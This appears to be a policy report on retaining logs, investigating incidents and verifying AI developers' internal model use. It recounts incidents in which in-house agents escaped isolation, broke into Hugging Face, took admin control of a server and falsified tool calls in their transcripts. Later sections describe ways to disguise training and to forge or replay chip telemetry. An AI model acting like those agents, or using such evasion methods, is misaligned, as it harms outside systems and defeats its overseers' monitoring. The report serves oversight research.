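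Anthropic could investigate only because it still had the conversations. It used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, to scan them, and staff then read 62 high-risk conversations that were not part of deliberate safety testing. They found no misuse in which the model had given an attacker practical help. With only labels, the company would have had nothing to scan, and if it had deleted text after 30 days, it could have rechecked only about one of the eleven months. Labels also cover only what the classifier's designers chose to look for, and a checker may need to look for something else.

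Sampling keeps the text of a small share of sessions. Suppose a developer stores a random 1% of its sessions. If staff broke a rule in *n* sessions, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is 95% for 300 offending sessions, about 10% for ten, and 1% for one. Sampling can therefore show whether a practice is common, but it will usually miss a single serious breach. The developer must not choose the sample, because it could leave out offending sessions.

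A company can review a sample of its transcripts without discarding the rest. Before the July disclosures, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for most it ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. After the incidents, it ran monitors over transcripts from its recent internal evaluations and found several misconfigured test environments that models had made use of, though none of these cases had compromised an outside system. It could widen the search because it still had the transcripts. Since storing transcripts costs much less than reviewing them, it makes sense to keep nearly everything for a while and review a sample, along with any session that metadata or a classifier marks as unusual.

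A developer can also keep the text itself and deposit only a hash of each entry with an outsider, like the hash that identifies a model's weights. The hashes reveal no secrets, and they let a checker confirm years later that the text is the original, provided the developer has kept it. A third party, such as a cloud provider or an auditor, could instead hold the text, encrypted so that the third party can't read it. The developer then couldn't secretly delete embarrassing entries, but thieves would have a second place from which to steal the text, or at least the encrypted copy.

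### The dispute over customers' data in 2026

AI companies and their customers argued over several of these arrangements in the second half of 2026. The argument began with zero data retention, under which the company that runs the model processes a request and then discards the text. Banks, law firms and other regulated businesses had come to expect it.

Anthropic withdrew the option for its Mythos-class models on June 9 and required 30 days' retention of prompts and outputs, because some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will get through. A system that checks each request without storing it may miss the pattern. Metz quotes Anthropic's own report, which warned that the policy could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors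 did not follow.

In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 19, 2026), OpenAI promised to keep offering zero data retention and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. Automated software looks for patterns across related requests, while the text stays on infrastructure that the customer controls or, in an option still under development, on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with the customer's keys. When the software raises an alert, OpenAI learns its category and severity but can't see the text, even if it decides to take action against the account. A customer who thinks the alert is wrong can choose to share the text in an appeal.

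On September 1 Anthropic announced a similar design, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and released a public beta in November. The 30-day requirement remains, but customers can keep the text in their own cloud accounts under their own keys. According to Metz, the cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which periodically scans the stored text. If the software finds a possible problem, it alerts both the customer and Anthropic, but only the customer can see the related text. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) adds that the record the system creates, called a Safety Case, contains neither prompts nor responses.

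| Arrangement | Who holds the text | Who can read flagged text | What the AI company receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | Anthropic, or the cloud provider on some platforms | Approved Anthropic reviewers | The text, through a controlled route |
| OpenAI, August | The customer, or OpenAI under the customer's keys | The customer | Category and severity of the alert |
| Anthropic, November | The customer, in its own cloud account | The customer | An alert without the text |

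By November the two companies had come close to agreement. Both accepted that checking requests one at a time misses serious misuse, and both relied on stored text, not on metadata alone, to find it. They had changed who holds the text and who reads it, which fits what customers had told Anthropic. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many customers already monitored their own staff for insider threats. Customers objected to having another company hold sensitive data, which meant notifying their own customers and changing contracts. They also wanted their own employees to review flagged conversations, since strict rules govern who may see material such as privileged legal documents.

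The episode is weaker evidence that 30 days is the right period. As Help Net Security pointed out in September, Anthropic argued for storing data for "a meaningful period of time" without showing why that meant 30 days. It also did not disclose how far back its scans look, so outsiders can't judge whether an attacker could escape them by spreading requests out over time. While customers waited for the new system, Anthropic let eligible ones use its Fable models with zero retention after all. Its real-time safety classifiers still covered that traffic, so the company may have judged the risk acceptable for customers it had vetted, but commercial pressure is at least as likely an explanation.

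Zero retention also has exceptions. In its documentation, OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw it from particular customers, after notifying them in writing, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI may then keep text that its classifiers flag and have people read it. A rule for internal use could work the same way, keeping text private by default and requiring written notice before anyone opens it.

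### What carries over to internal use

The customer arrangements work because two companies with different interests each hold part of the evidence. Anthropic still has the alert if a bank deletes its text, and the bank can produce the text if Anthropic's software raises a false alarm. When a developer uses its own model, it writes and stores the prompts, runs the classifier and receives the alert. Moving the text into storage that the user controls changes nothing, because the developer is the user.

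The published retention rules also apply to models that a company offers to others. In November, Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which lists the models subject to the 30-day rule, named six, all from its Mythos and Fable lines. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a report the company published in August, describes another model that Anthropic planned to use only internally and rated as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. The customer rule therefore did not cover that model, even though it was more capable than any then on the list.

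By the end of August, Anthropic had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other forms of internal work by agents using its frontier models. This requires keeping the text at least until the monitor has read it, but the company's August post gives no retention period after that. Coverage was also incomplete, and the August report included a case in which unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources with no monitoring.

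Several of the customers' objections do not apply when a developer keeps its own text, because it doesn't have to take on a new vendor and no other company's employees read the material. The concerns about staff privacy, theft and chilled discussion remain, and the concern about secrecy returns as soon as an outsider has access. The second alert is therefore the most useful idea to borrow. A regulator or auditor could receive the category and severity of each alert when the developer does, without the text. It could then count the alerts and ask about any that the developer closed without an explanation. The developer could clear itself by letting the regulator or auditor read the relevant session, much as OpenAI's customers can when they appeal.

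Some evidence suggests that a company shouldn't be the only judge of its own alerts. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which left those environments in use too long. The company reported this itself, and the reviewers may simply have been overworked, since Anthropic was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. An outside body with a copy of the alerts might have noticed the dismissals sooner, but without the logged content it couldn't have told which dismissals were mistaken.

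Ideally, someone other than the developer would run the classifier as well, because the contractor case shows how easily a setting can switch one off. When customers use Anthropic's models through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud, the cloud provider operates the safeguards and the data stays within its environment. A provider that rents chips to a developer could do the same for the developer's internal sessions, though some of these providers invest in AI developers or compete with them. The outside body would still need the metadata to check that every session had reached the classifier.

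## What outsiders learned from developers' logs in 2026

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents that a developer was running in-house entered computer systems without permission. Investigators later reconstructed much of what the agents did, mostly from the developers' own logs. The best-documented case is an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, between July 11 and July 13. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased model that only a few OpenAI staff used, so outsiders had no reason to suspect it.

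### How two companies traced one attack

Hugging Face detected the intrusion through its own security telemetry and had cut off the attackers by July 13. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, the company analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events to work out the order of the attack and which credentials the intruders had taken. It could tell that a swarm of AI agents was responsible, but not which model powered them. A victim's logs record the actions that reach its systems, and those actions seldom identify the model behind them.

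OpenAI, by contrast, held transcripts of its agents' work but didn't know that the agents had attacked anyone. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) states that on July 17 the company contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about unusual account activity on OpenAI's network led its staff to a cybersecurity evaluation. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service and asked Hugging Face to replace them.

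Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a chronology based on a talk OpenAI gave in August, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realized it was investigating the same incident as Hugging Face. OpenAI could have found the link alone by searching its transcripts for Hugging Face's name, but nobody had a reason to. Hugging Face could hardly have proved the link without OpenAI's help.

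Hugging Face later published a fuller reconstruction, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). It covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. Hugging Face recovered these from the agents' own logs on an outside machine that the agents had taken over, then matched them with its platform's logs. This gave it some records of the attacker's side that OpenAI did not control. It was partly luck that the agents worked through a machine that kept logs and that Hugging Face could reach, and Hugging Face still retrieved only some of the logs.

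### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI's records contained signs of trouble long before July. The agents could install software only through an internal package server, and on April 20 one of them wrote a file to it, the first such file OpenAI has found. In May, agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another began exchanging messages through the server. By May 26 some had used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access around that time.

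On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and found that agents were using the server as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The server failed under the load on July 4. The next day responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of it, and they took it offline and replaced it. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7, and by July 8 agents were on the internet again.

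Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to notice and act on several warnings. OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not understand the significance of the message board. The logging had worked well enough, and more records would probably not have changed the decision. Sending the June 27 alert to an outside body might have changed it, if that body could insist on an explanation.

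OpenAI preserved the old server's storage when it took the machine offline. According to Willison's chronology, the company deleted the agents' messages, but presumably only from the working system, because OpenAI could still date the earliest files months later. If it had wiped the storage to get the service running again, investigators would have lost much of the history before July.

The transcripts recorded the agents' reasoning and commands during the attack, but OpenAI had focused its automated monitoring on internal coding agents, not research workloads. The company claims that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI expanded the system after learning what the attack looked like. The outside investigation did not assess the claim.

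### How long discovery and disclosure took

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed the unauthorized access by its models described in the previous section. The earliest case dated from April. Anthropic searched its own records, and outsiders saw its account of the results. By October METR was investigating the breaches, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, on terms that the companies set.

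In another case, OpenAI agents accessed a government Medicare portal on June 18. OpenAI knew of this in August but did not tell the government until September 10. The portal's operator presumably had its own record of the visit, but that record was of little use among many thousands of others if the operator didn't know which one to look for.

The table gives the delays. Where only the month is public, it shows the shortest and longest possible number of days.

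| Incident | Date | Developer knew | Developer told others | Days until developer knew | Days until it told others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models entered outside systems | April (earliest) | by July 30 | July 30 (public) | at most 120 | 91 to 120 |
| OpenAI's agents reached the internet without permission | May 26 | around May 26 | August 5 (public talk) | about 0 | 71 |
| OpenAI's agents accessed a Medicare portal | June 18 | August | September 10 (government) | 44 to 74 | 84 |
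| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | July 11 | July 20 | July 20 (Hugging Face), July 21 (public) | 9 | 9 or 10 |

OpenAI's quickest disclosure was of the attack that the victim had already announced. Almost all of the delay in disclosing the May 26 activity came after staff had noticed it, and better logging would not have shortened that part. A 30-day limit on stored text would have erased the record of the April and June events before Anthropic disclosed or OpenAI discovered them.

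A regulator can't use these delays to estimate how long such incidents usually go unnoticed, because the table includes only those that came to light. An incident confined to a developer's own network has no outside victim to report it. Other counts suggest that the known cases are a small part of the total. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which major developers' agents acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI and called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The two counts use different definitions, and the attorney general has reason to count generously.

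All the cases in the table also involve agents that did something their developer had not intended. The developers had good reason to investigate once they knew, and the agents were mostly running in evaluations or training, where companies tend to log heavily. The cases therefore provide little evidence about whether logs would expose a developer deliberately breaking a rule on internal use.

### What METR and Redwood Research could check

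On July 29 OpenAI agreed to let METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, examine the agents' behavior. Two METR staff and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's technical report. It is 91 pages long, compared with 37 for OpenAI's report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

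OpenAI set the period, June 26 to July 13, and agreed on seven questions with the investigators, such as which models took part, what their reasoning was and whether they tried to conceal anything. The scope left out the message boards in May, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure and the quality of OpenAI's investigation. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

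The investigators worked from a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and reasoning. They could not search OpenAI's infrastructure directly, so they requested data and OpenAI's staff extracted it.

How OpenAI selected the transcripts mattered. For the first two visits, METR had about 285 that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, a method that tends to find only what the searcher already knows about. After METR pointed out that the data might be incomplete, OpenAI used a simpler rule and supplied all 1,196 transcripts from the relevant evaluation and period, for the two models involved, that mentioned the board's location.

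METR then tested how complete the new set was by picking 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. If 5% of the messages had no matching transcript, a sample of 100 would have about a 99% chance of including at least one of them. But many transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's work, partly because its software environment had reset, so METR estimated that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

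This check is useful because it doesn't rely on any single set of records, but both sets came from OpenAI. It would expose a missing transcript if the agent's messages were still on the board, but not an agent that was missing from both sets or had never posted there.

The transcripts also lacked timestamps for each action, which are basic to an audit trail. They showed only roughly when each agent started and finished. OpenAI told METR that it could not reconstruct the missing timestamps with the time and computing power available. METR estimated them by its own method and checked the estimates against 20 exact timestamps that OpenAI retrieved.

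Reading the transcripts was a bigger problem than obtaining them, because many were millions of tokens long. METR used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models, or roughly $300 per transcript, though some of this paid for experiments. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, did most of the reading. They made errors that the investigators took some time to catch, and one agent's summary played down a plainly deceptive act. METR saw no sign that the model had lied to it but couldn't rule this out.

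### Whether anyone authenticated the logs

METR did not independently verify that the logs were the original and complete output of OpenAI's systems. OpenAI assured the investigators that the transcripts were unredacted, and they noticed no evidence to the contrary. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped OpenAI validate key findings, but OpenAI describes it as one of the experts retained to assist its outside lawyers. Its involvement makes OpenAI's account more credible but does not give the public an independent check.

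Agents could also falsify the records. METR estimated that in more than 7% of the transcripts, agents had deliberately falsified tool calls so that the transcript showed a different command from the one that ran. The falsified calls it found were small experiments and easy to spot. Agents also tried to delete or edit messages, apparently without success.

METR was less certain about what happened after the period it reviewed. By July 19, agents had obtained administrator rights over the system that hosted the message board, and OpenAI copied the board on July 20. The agents could therefore have altered the evidence before OpenAI copied it, although METR thinks this is unlikely because they had little reason to. Logs that agents can reach need a protected copy elsewhere.

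Hugging Face's records provide the best outside corroboration. The company matched the agents' recovered logs with its own, and METR's analysis of OpenAI's transcripts supports Hugging Face's statement that it cut off access on July 13. The records of two companies with different interests therefore agree on the timing. This confirms only what the agents did to Hugging Face, since the evidence about the message board, the agents' reasoning and the number of agents involved came from OpenAI.

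The jointly published reports by OpenAI and METR corroborate each other less than they might seem to, because METR relied on OpenAI's data and OpenAI's report drew on METR's work. METR also did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking that report's claims was outside the agreed scope.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from METR's report except the high-level scope and terms of the work. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed the number of times the agents' environments had reset, which would have helped readers judge why parts of the transcripts were missing. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, no redaction removed anything important to its conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on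 this, though METR has a reputation to protect and says on its *Featured Research* page that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments.

The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to have broader access, including the ability to run the models involved and analyze their training data. In the Hugging Face case, METR could not query the main model because OpenAI had deactivated, encrypted and restricted it after the attack. This was a sensible safety measure, but it left METR with transcripts as its main evidence of why the model behaved as it did.

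### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR had already tried a broader approach than incident investigations, which start with a known event, in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and see those models' raw reasoning. They also gave METR non-public information on how they used and monitored AI internally and how quickly their models were advancing.

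METR examined the companies instead of waiting for a particular model to be released, so its assessment could cover models that might never reach the public. It asked whether agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning one that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. It judged that between mid-February and mid-March the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not to make it very hard to find and shut down. Two months later, OpenAI's agents were exchanging messages on the package server. This fits METR's conclusion, although it was not a rogue deployment, since OpenAI had started those agents itself.

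METR relied largely on the companies' own accounts of their everyday use of AI. It prepared a private report for each company, asked which non-public information it could disclose, and then wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve the final text, which METR considers an improvement on some earlier arrangements. However, they received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

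METR says that the pilot was "not designed to provide robust accountability". Any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its non-public information, so readers can't tell whether any company besides the four named took part and left. If companies with worse findings were more likely to leave, the published results would look better than the industry as a whole. There is no evidence that this happened, but a silent withdrawal would not leave any public evidence.

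The companies could also remove or anonymize any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It acknowledges that it set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. METR attributes some of these choices to its need for good working relationships with them. The choices probably bias the details more than the main conclusion, which is not flattering to the companies.

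METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the exercise as the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development to date. This may well be true, but the lack of alternatives explains it as much as the method does. METR plans to repeat the process in late 2026 and wants clearer standards for what companies disclose to assessors and to the public.

### Who decides what evaluators publish

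By autumn, developers were offering to let outside evaluators work inside their companies for longer periods. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said these evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) describes an open letter, backed by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, that set out conditions for these arrangements.

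On October 13, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that the two companies had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the discussions told Reuters that both companies were still asking for strict editorial control as recently as October 5. One of the sources said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on by October 8.

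The companies feared that evaluators could take secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch evaluators at work, and barring anyone working inside one developer from working inside another. According to Reuters, a contract already in use can prevent evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it has worked with before control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models operate. That exception could matter because a company has had the least chance to influence the independence of new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text. It said that it redacts confidential information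 as standard practice and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

Both replies let the developer decide what is confidential, and much of the evidence about internal use could qualify. A fairer arrangement would let someone who works for neither side and is bound by secrecy settle disputes over redactions. Evaluators could also publish how many passages a developer removed and the reason for each.

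In November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which study the behavior or inner workings of AI systems. ITPro reports that, depending on the evaluation, these groups can see some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, such as model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo will also see records of behavior that OpenAI flagged and of how it intervened. That could let Apollo examine how OpenAI handled warnings like those in May and June, which METR could not do in its August investigation. The published list of resources does not include access logs or inference-job records, which evaluators would need to look for activity that nobody had flagged.

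## Experiments that identify training from chip telemetry

An accelerator's power draw and memory use can be measured even when the job it is running is unregistered and bypasses the access service. In 2026 several teams tested what a checker could learn from such readings, and most tried to determine whether a chip was training a model or doing something else.

### What a chip reports about itself

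NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI accelerators, supplies a software library called NVML that lets an administrator query a GPU while it works. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine NVML counters once a second without measurably slowing the chip.

| Counter | What it measures | What a checker might infer |
|---|---|---|
| Processor utilization | Share of recent time in which the chip was running any program | Whether the chip is busy |
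| Memory utilization | Share of recent time in which the chip was reading or writing its memory | Whether the work moves a lot of data |
| Memory used | Amount of memory occupied | Rough size of the model and its working data |
| Power draw | Watts | How hard the chip is working, and in what rhythm |
| Temperature | Degrees | Whether a heavy load has lasted |
| Clock speeds (processor and memory, two counters) | Speed at which each part runs | Whether the chip is running below its normal speed |
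| Traffic with the host computer (sent and received, two counters) | Data per second | When the chip loads data or saves results |

These readings contain no text or weights because each one is a total or an average. The power figure for one second reflects trillions of multiplications, and many different prompts would produce the same figure. The readings are also far too small to hold a model. Nine numbers a second come to 777,600 a day, or about 3 megabytes at 4 bytes each, while the weights of a large model are hundreds of gigabytes.

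Developers still have a reason to keep chip telemetry confidential, since it could show a competitor when a large training run began. Faster measurements also reveal more. Rahman and Tajdari cite an experiment in which the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable revealed the structure of the neural network it was running. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) lists other attacks that recovered weights or reconstructed users' text. A rule that gives a checker access to telemetry should therefore specify which readings the checker may take and how often.

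### Rahman and Tajdari's classifier

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs totaling about 117 GPU-hours on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to NVIDIA's B200 data-center accelerator. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. The researchers tried to disguise 421 of the training runs as something else.

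The researchers cut the recordings into overlapping 30-second windows and calculated 166 figures for each, such as the average power, how much it varied and whether it rose and fell at regular intervals. They then trained a random forest of 400 decision trees. Each tree sorts a window by a series of yes-or-no questions about the figures, and the trees vote on the answer. The researchers trained the forest on four-fifths of the runs, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until every run had served as a test. They kept all the windows from one run together so that the forest couldn't score well by recognizing a run it had already seen.

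The forest classified 98.2% of the windows correctly as training or not training. It caught 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. Rahman and Tajdari present this as a baseline without disguises, but the test drew on 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, which must include nearly all the disguised ones. Because they split the data by run, the forest had probably trained on other runs with the same disguise.

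The researchers also left each GPU model out of the training data in turn and tested the forest on the missing one. Accuracy was at least 99.4%, so a regulator might not need examples from every type of chip. Forests trained on only one GPU model did worse, and those trained only on a consumer GPU often had accuracy below 50% on data-center chips.

A false-positive rate of 3% matters more in a large data center where few chips are training than it did in the experiment. Suppose a regulator checks one window from each of 10,000 chips, of which 100 are training. At these rates, the forest would flag about 99 of the 100 and about 303 of the other 9,900, so about a quarter of the flagged chips would be training. In the experiment, 97.4% of the flagged windows came from training, because most of the runs were training runs.

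The regulator could flag a chip only if most of its windows over an hour looked like training. This would remove scattered errors but not systematic ones, because an inference job that resembles training will keep resembling it from one window to the next. The regulator could also change how many trees must vote for training before the forest raises a flag. Rahman and Tajdari suggest that a regulator looking for covert training would accept more false alarms than a cloud company that doesn't want to trouble its customers.

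### Detection of disguised training

Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari alternately improved the disguises and the classifier. They grouped the disguises into 20 families and tested each family on a classifier trained on other families but not on that one. The table compares the results with those of a classifier trained only on undisguised work.

| Round | Families | Detected by a classifier that had seen no disguises | Detected by a classifier that had seen other disguises |
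|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | 6 | 0–91% | 80–100% |
| 3 | 2 | 52–60% | 87–100% |
| 4, one GPU | 3 | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several GPUs | 4 | 72–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5, designed with knowledge of the classifier | 2 | not tested | 43–87% |

Once the classifier had learned from examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time. Regulators would therefore benefit from a steady supply of new examples, though they can't expect to have examples of every disguise.

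The classifier detected unfamiliar disguises at an average rate of 92.2% across the 20 families. That average overstates how well it would work against an operator trying to hide a run, who would choose the most effective disguise. For the hardest family, from round five, the average detection rate was 42.6%. Even that rate might expose a long run if the detections were spread throughout it, because a chip that triggers the classifier in 40% of its windows would soon stand out from one that does so in 3%. If the classifier instead flagged every window of some runs and none of others, watching for longer would not help.

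In round five, Rahman and Tajdari assumed that the operator had obtained the classifier and studied how it worked, which they call a disaster scenario for governance. But they also published the classifier and invited others to defeat it, which is a good way to find its weaknesses. A regulator who did the same would have to assume that developers had studied the classifier. She could instead publish the method and keep the working version secret, but a monitored developer might then be unable to challenge a false alarm.

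The results for several GPUs are the most relevant to large training runs, which need more than one chip. Rahman and Tajdari attribute these results to the distinctive traffic between GPUs that train one model together. The only traffic their nine counters measure is between a chip and its host computer, so the classifier must have detected the traffic between GPUs indirectly, presumably from brief drops in power and utilization as chips waited for one another.

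### Energy per token and power per second

Rahman and Tajdari also argue that physics limits how well anyone can disguise training. A training step begins with a forward pass, in which the model makes predictions as it does in inference. A backward pass then calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Finally, an optimizer update changes the weights. Training on a token therefore takes about three times the computation and energy of reading it. An operator can spread this energy use over time or train less, but can't train the model without it.

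This argument is about energy per token, whereas a chip's power counter measures energy per second. Suppose a chip draws 600 watts at full load and can read 3 million tokens in 10 seconds, using 6,000 joules. Training on the same tokens would take about 30 seconds and 18,000 joules, also at 600 watts. A checker can't tell from the power counter whether the chip spent those 30 seconds training on 3 million tokens or reading 9 million. She would need a reliable token count, which the nine counters don't include. The developer's job records include one, but a developer hiding the training could enter 9 million.

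In practice, training often draws more power than inference, as it did in measurements from Microsoft's cloud that Rahman and Tajdari cite. The difference is plausible because a chip generating text one token at a time spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. But reading a long prompt keeps the arithmetic units much busier. The researchers examined 286 kinds of non-training work on an H100 GPU, and 101 of them (35%) fell within training's range of arithmetic intensity, the number of calculations a chip does for each byte it moves to or from memory. Prompt reading by language models came closest to training.

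For this reason, the second stage of their recommended classifier, which separates training from inference, relies on how the readings vary and repeat and ignores the absolute levels of power, memory use and clock speed. Gargiulo and Kulp found a reason this works when they measured the current flowing into a GPU. The optimizer update depends mainly on memory speed, so it draws less current than the forward and backward passes before it. In their recordings, training stood out mostly because of this regular dip, not because it used more power.

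Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) show in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that the energy an operation uses depends partly on choices the operator makes, so energy isn't a fixed measure of computation. In their measurements on A100 GPUs, a power record alone only weakly limited how much hidden work could have taken place, but the limit was considerably tighter if the checker could rerun the declared work. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), the same researchers model a meter on a whole facility. The meter in their model detects a regular schedule rather than training itself.

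### Counters that the operator can forge

NVML runs on the GPU's host computer, so whoever controls that computer can alter the readings before a checker receives them. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, note that someone with full control of the host can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters. An operator could also replay readings recorded during permitted inference while the chip does something else. No improvement to the classifier would detect this, because the replayed readings would come from real inference.

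Rahman and Tajdari state that their results depend on genuine readings. The chip would have to protect its counters and sign the data it sends, and the monitoring software would have to prove that nobody had replaced it. Kimpson and colleagues note that such protections don't yet exist. Rahman and Tajdari did compare one desktop GPU's power counter with a meter at the wall socket during 49 workloads, and the two agreed fairly well on ordinary work. Some disguises made the rest of the computer draw 180 to 230 watts, against 68 to 80 for ordinary work. The meter captured this extra power, but the GPU's counters missed it. The comparison shows that the counters are accurate when nobody interferes with them, but it doesn't test whether someone could tamper with them.

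The risk of forged readings depends on who runs the machine. A developer that rents virtual machines normally controls only its own software, so the cloud company can read the counters without the developer's help. A developer that owns its data center controls everything, and one that rents whole machines may control nearly as much. These last two cases matter most for investigating internal use, because the developer under investigation would supply the readings.

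Monfared and colleagues tried to do without trusted counters. Their checker times how long the chip takes to solve puzzles that require a known amount of computation, because a chip busy with other work will answer late. To test memory use, the checker also fills 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data and, at unpredictable moments, asks for a calculation that depends on it. If the operator has moved the data out to make room for a model, the answer takes over 350 milliseconds longer. In one trial, a 72-billion-parameter model was too large to share the memory with the test data, and the delay was clearly visible.

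These tests could help a checker investigate a developer's claim that a group of chips was idle. They can't show whether a busy chip is training or running a model, and Monfared and colleagues do not measure how often the tests give the wrong answer. Running the puzzles continuously slowed legitimate models noticeably, while the memory test hardly slowed them but occupied most of the chip's memory.

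The other approach is to measure the chip from outside. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of an H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of other work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it hadn't seen. It caught at least 99% of the training under three unfamiliar disguises, but only 48–88%, depending on the model, under a fourth. Adding a rule for detecting the optimizer update raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also made training take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. The operator can't edit the probe's readings, but an auditor has to get into the data center, install the probe and make sure nobody tampers with it.

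Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe with a detector that learned only the work the operator had declared, rather than what training looks like, and raised an alarm at anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, disguised or not, and caught all 188 episodes of hidden training in one day's recordings, with a median delay of three seconds.

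The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. That left less than half an hour of inference, too little for Kimpson to rule out a rate of about six false alarms an hour. The method also depends on recordings that contain only declared work. If undeclared work gets into them, the detector can miss hidden training while appearing to work normally. The checker therefore has to witness the recording and keep testing the detector with training she knows about.

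An alarm from this detector means the chip did something undeclared, which may be neither training nor against the rules. Non-AI work set it off almost continuously. A regulator would therefore need a procedure for asking the operator what happened before drawing any conclusion. Developers would also have to declare their work in detail, which could be hard for research staff who change what they run several times a day.

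### From a few chips to a large cluster

All of these experiments were much smaller than a real training run. Kimpson used one GPU and a model with 168 million parameters, while Rahman and Tajdari used up to eight GPUs in one computer and trained models with up to 70 billion parameters. Rahman and Tajdari expect larger runs to remain distinctive because the chips have to communicate so much. This is plausible, but nobody has tested their classifier on thousands of chips. They also tested only NVIDIA GPUs released since 2020, which leaves out Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips.

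The choice of workloads is a bigger problem for anyone studying internal use. Rahman and Tajdari did not test inference that serves many users at once, which is how a developer would normally run a model for its staff. Their list of training runs also has no category for reinforcement learning, which includes inference phases. A classifier that reported inference during those phases would correctly identify what the chip was doing but miss that it was part of training.

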